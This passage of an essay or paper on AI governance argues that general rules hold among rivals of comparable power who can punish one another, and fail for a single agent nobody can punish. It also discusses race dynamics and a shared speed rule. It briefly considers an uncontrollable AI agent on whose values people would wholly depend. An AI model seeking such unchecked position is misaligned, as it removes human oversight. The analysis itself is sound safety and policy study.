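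The argument for general rules therefore holds best among rivals of comparable power, where each has something to lose and the others can punish it. Such rivals could be several AI companies, two large states or many AI systems. The argument fails for a single agent that nobody can punish. Institutions can do least in that case, and people would depend entirely on what the agent valued, so technical work on alignment matters most there.

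Extra competitors can make a race more dangerous, as they do in Gan's model, so keeping power spread out can conflict with making the race safer. A shared rule on speed would reduce this conflict, because it could let several developers remain strong enough to check one another without racing.
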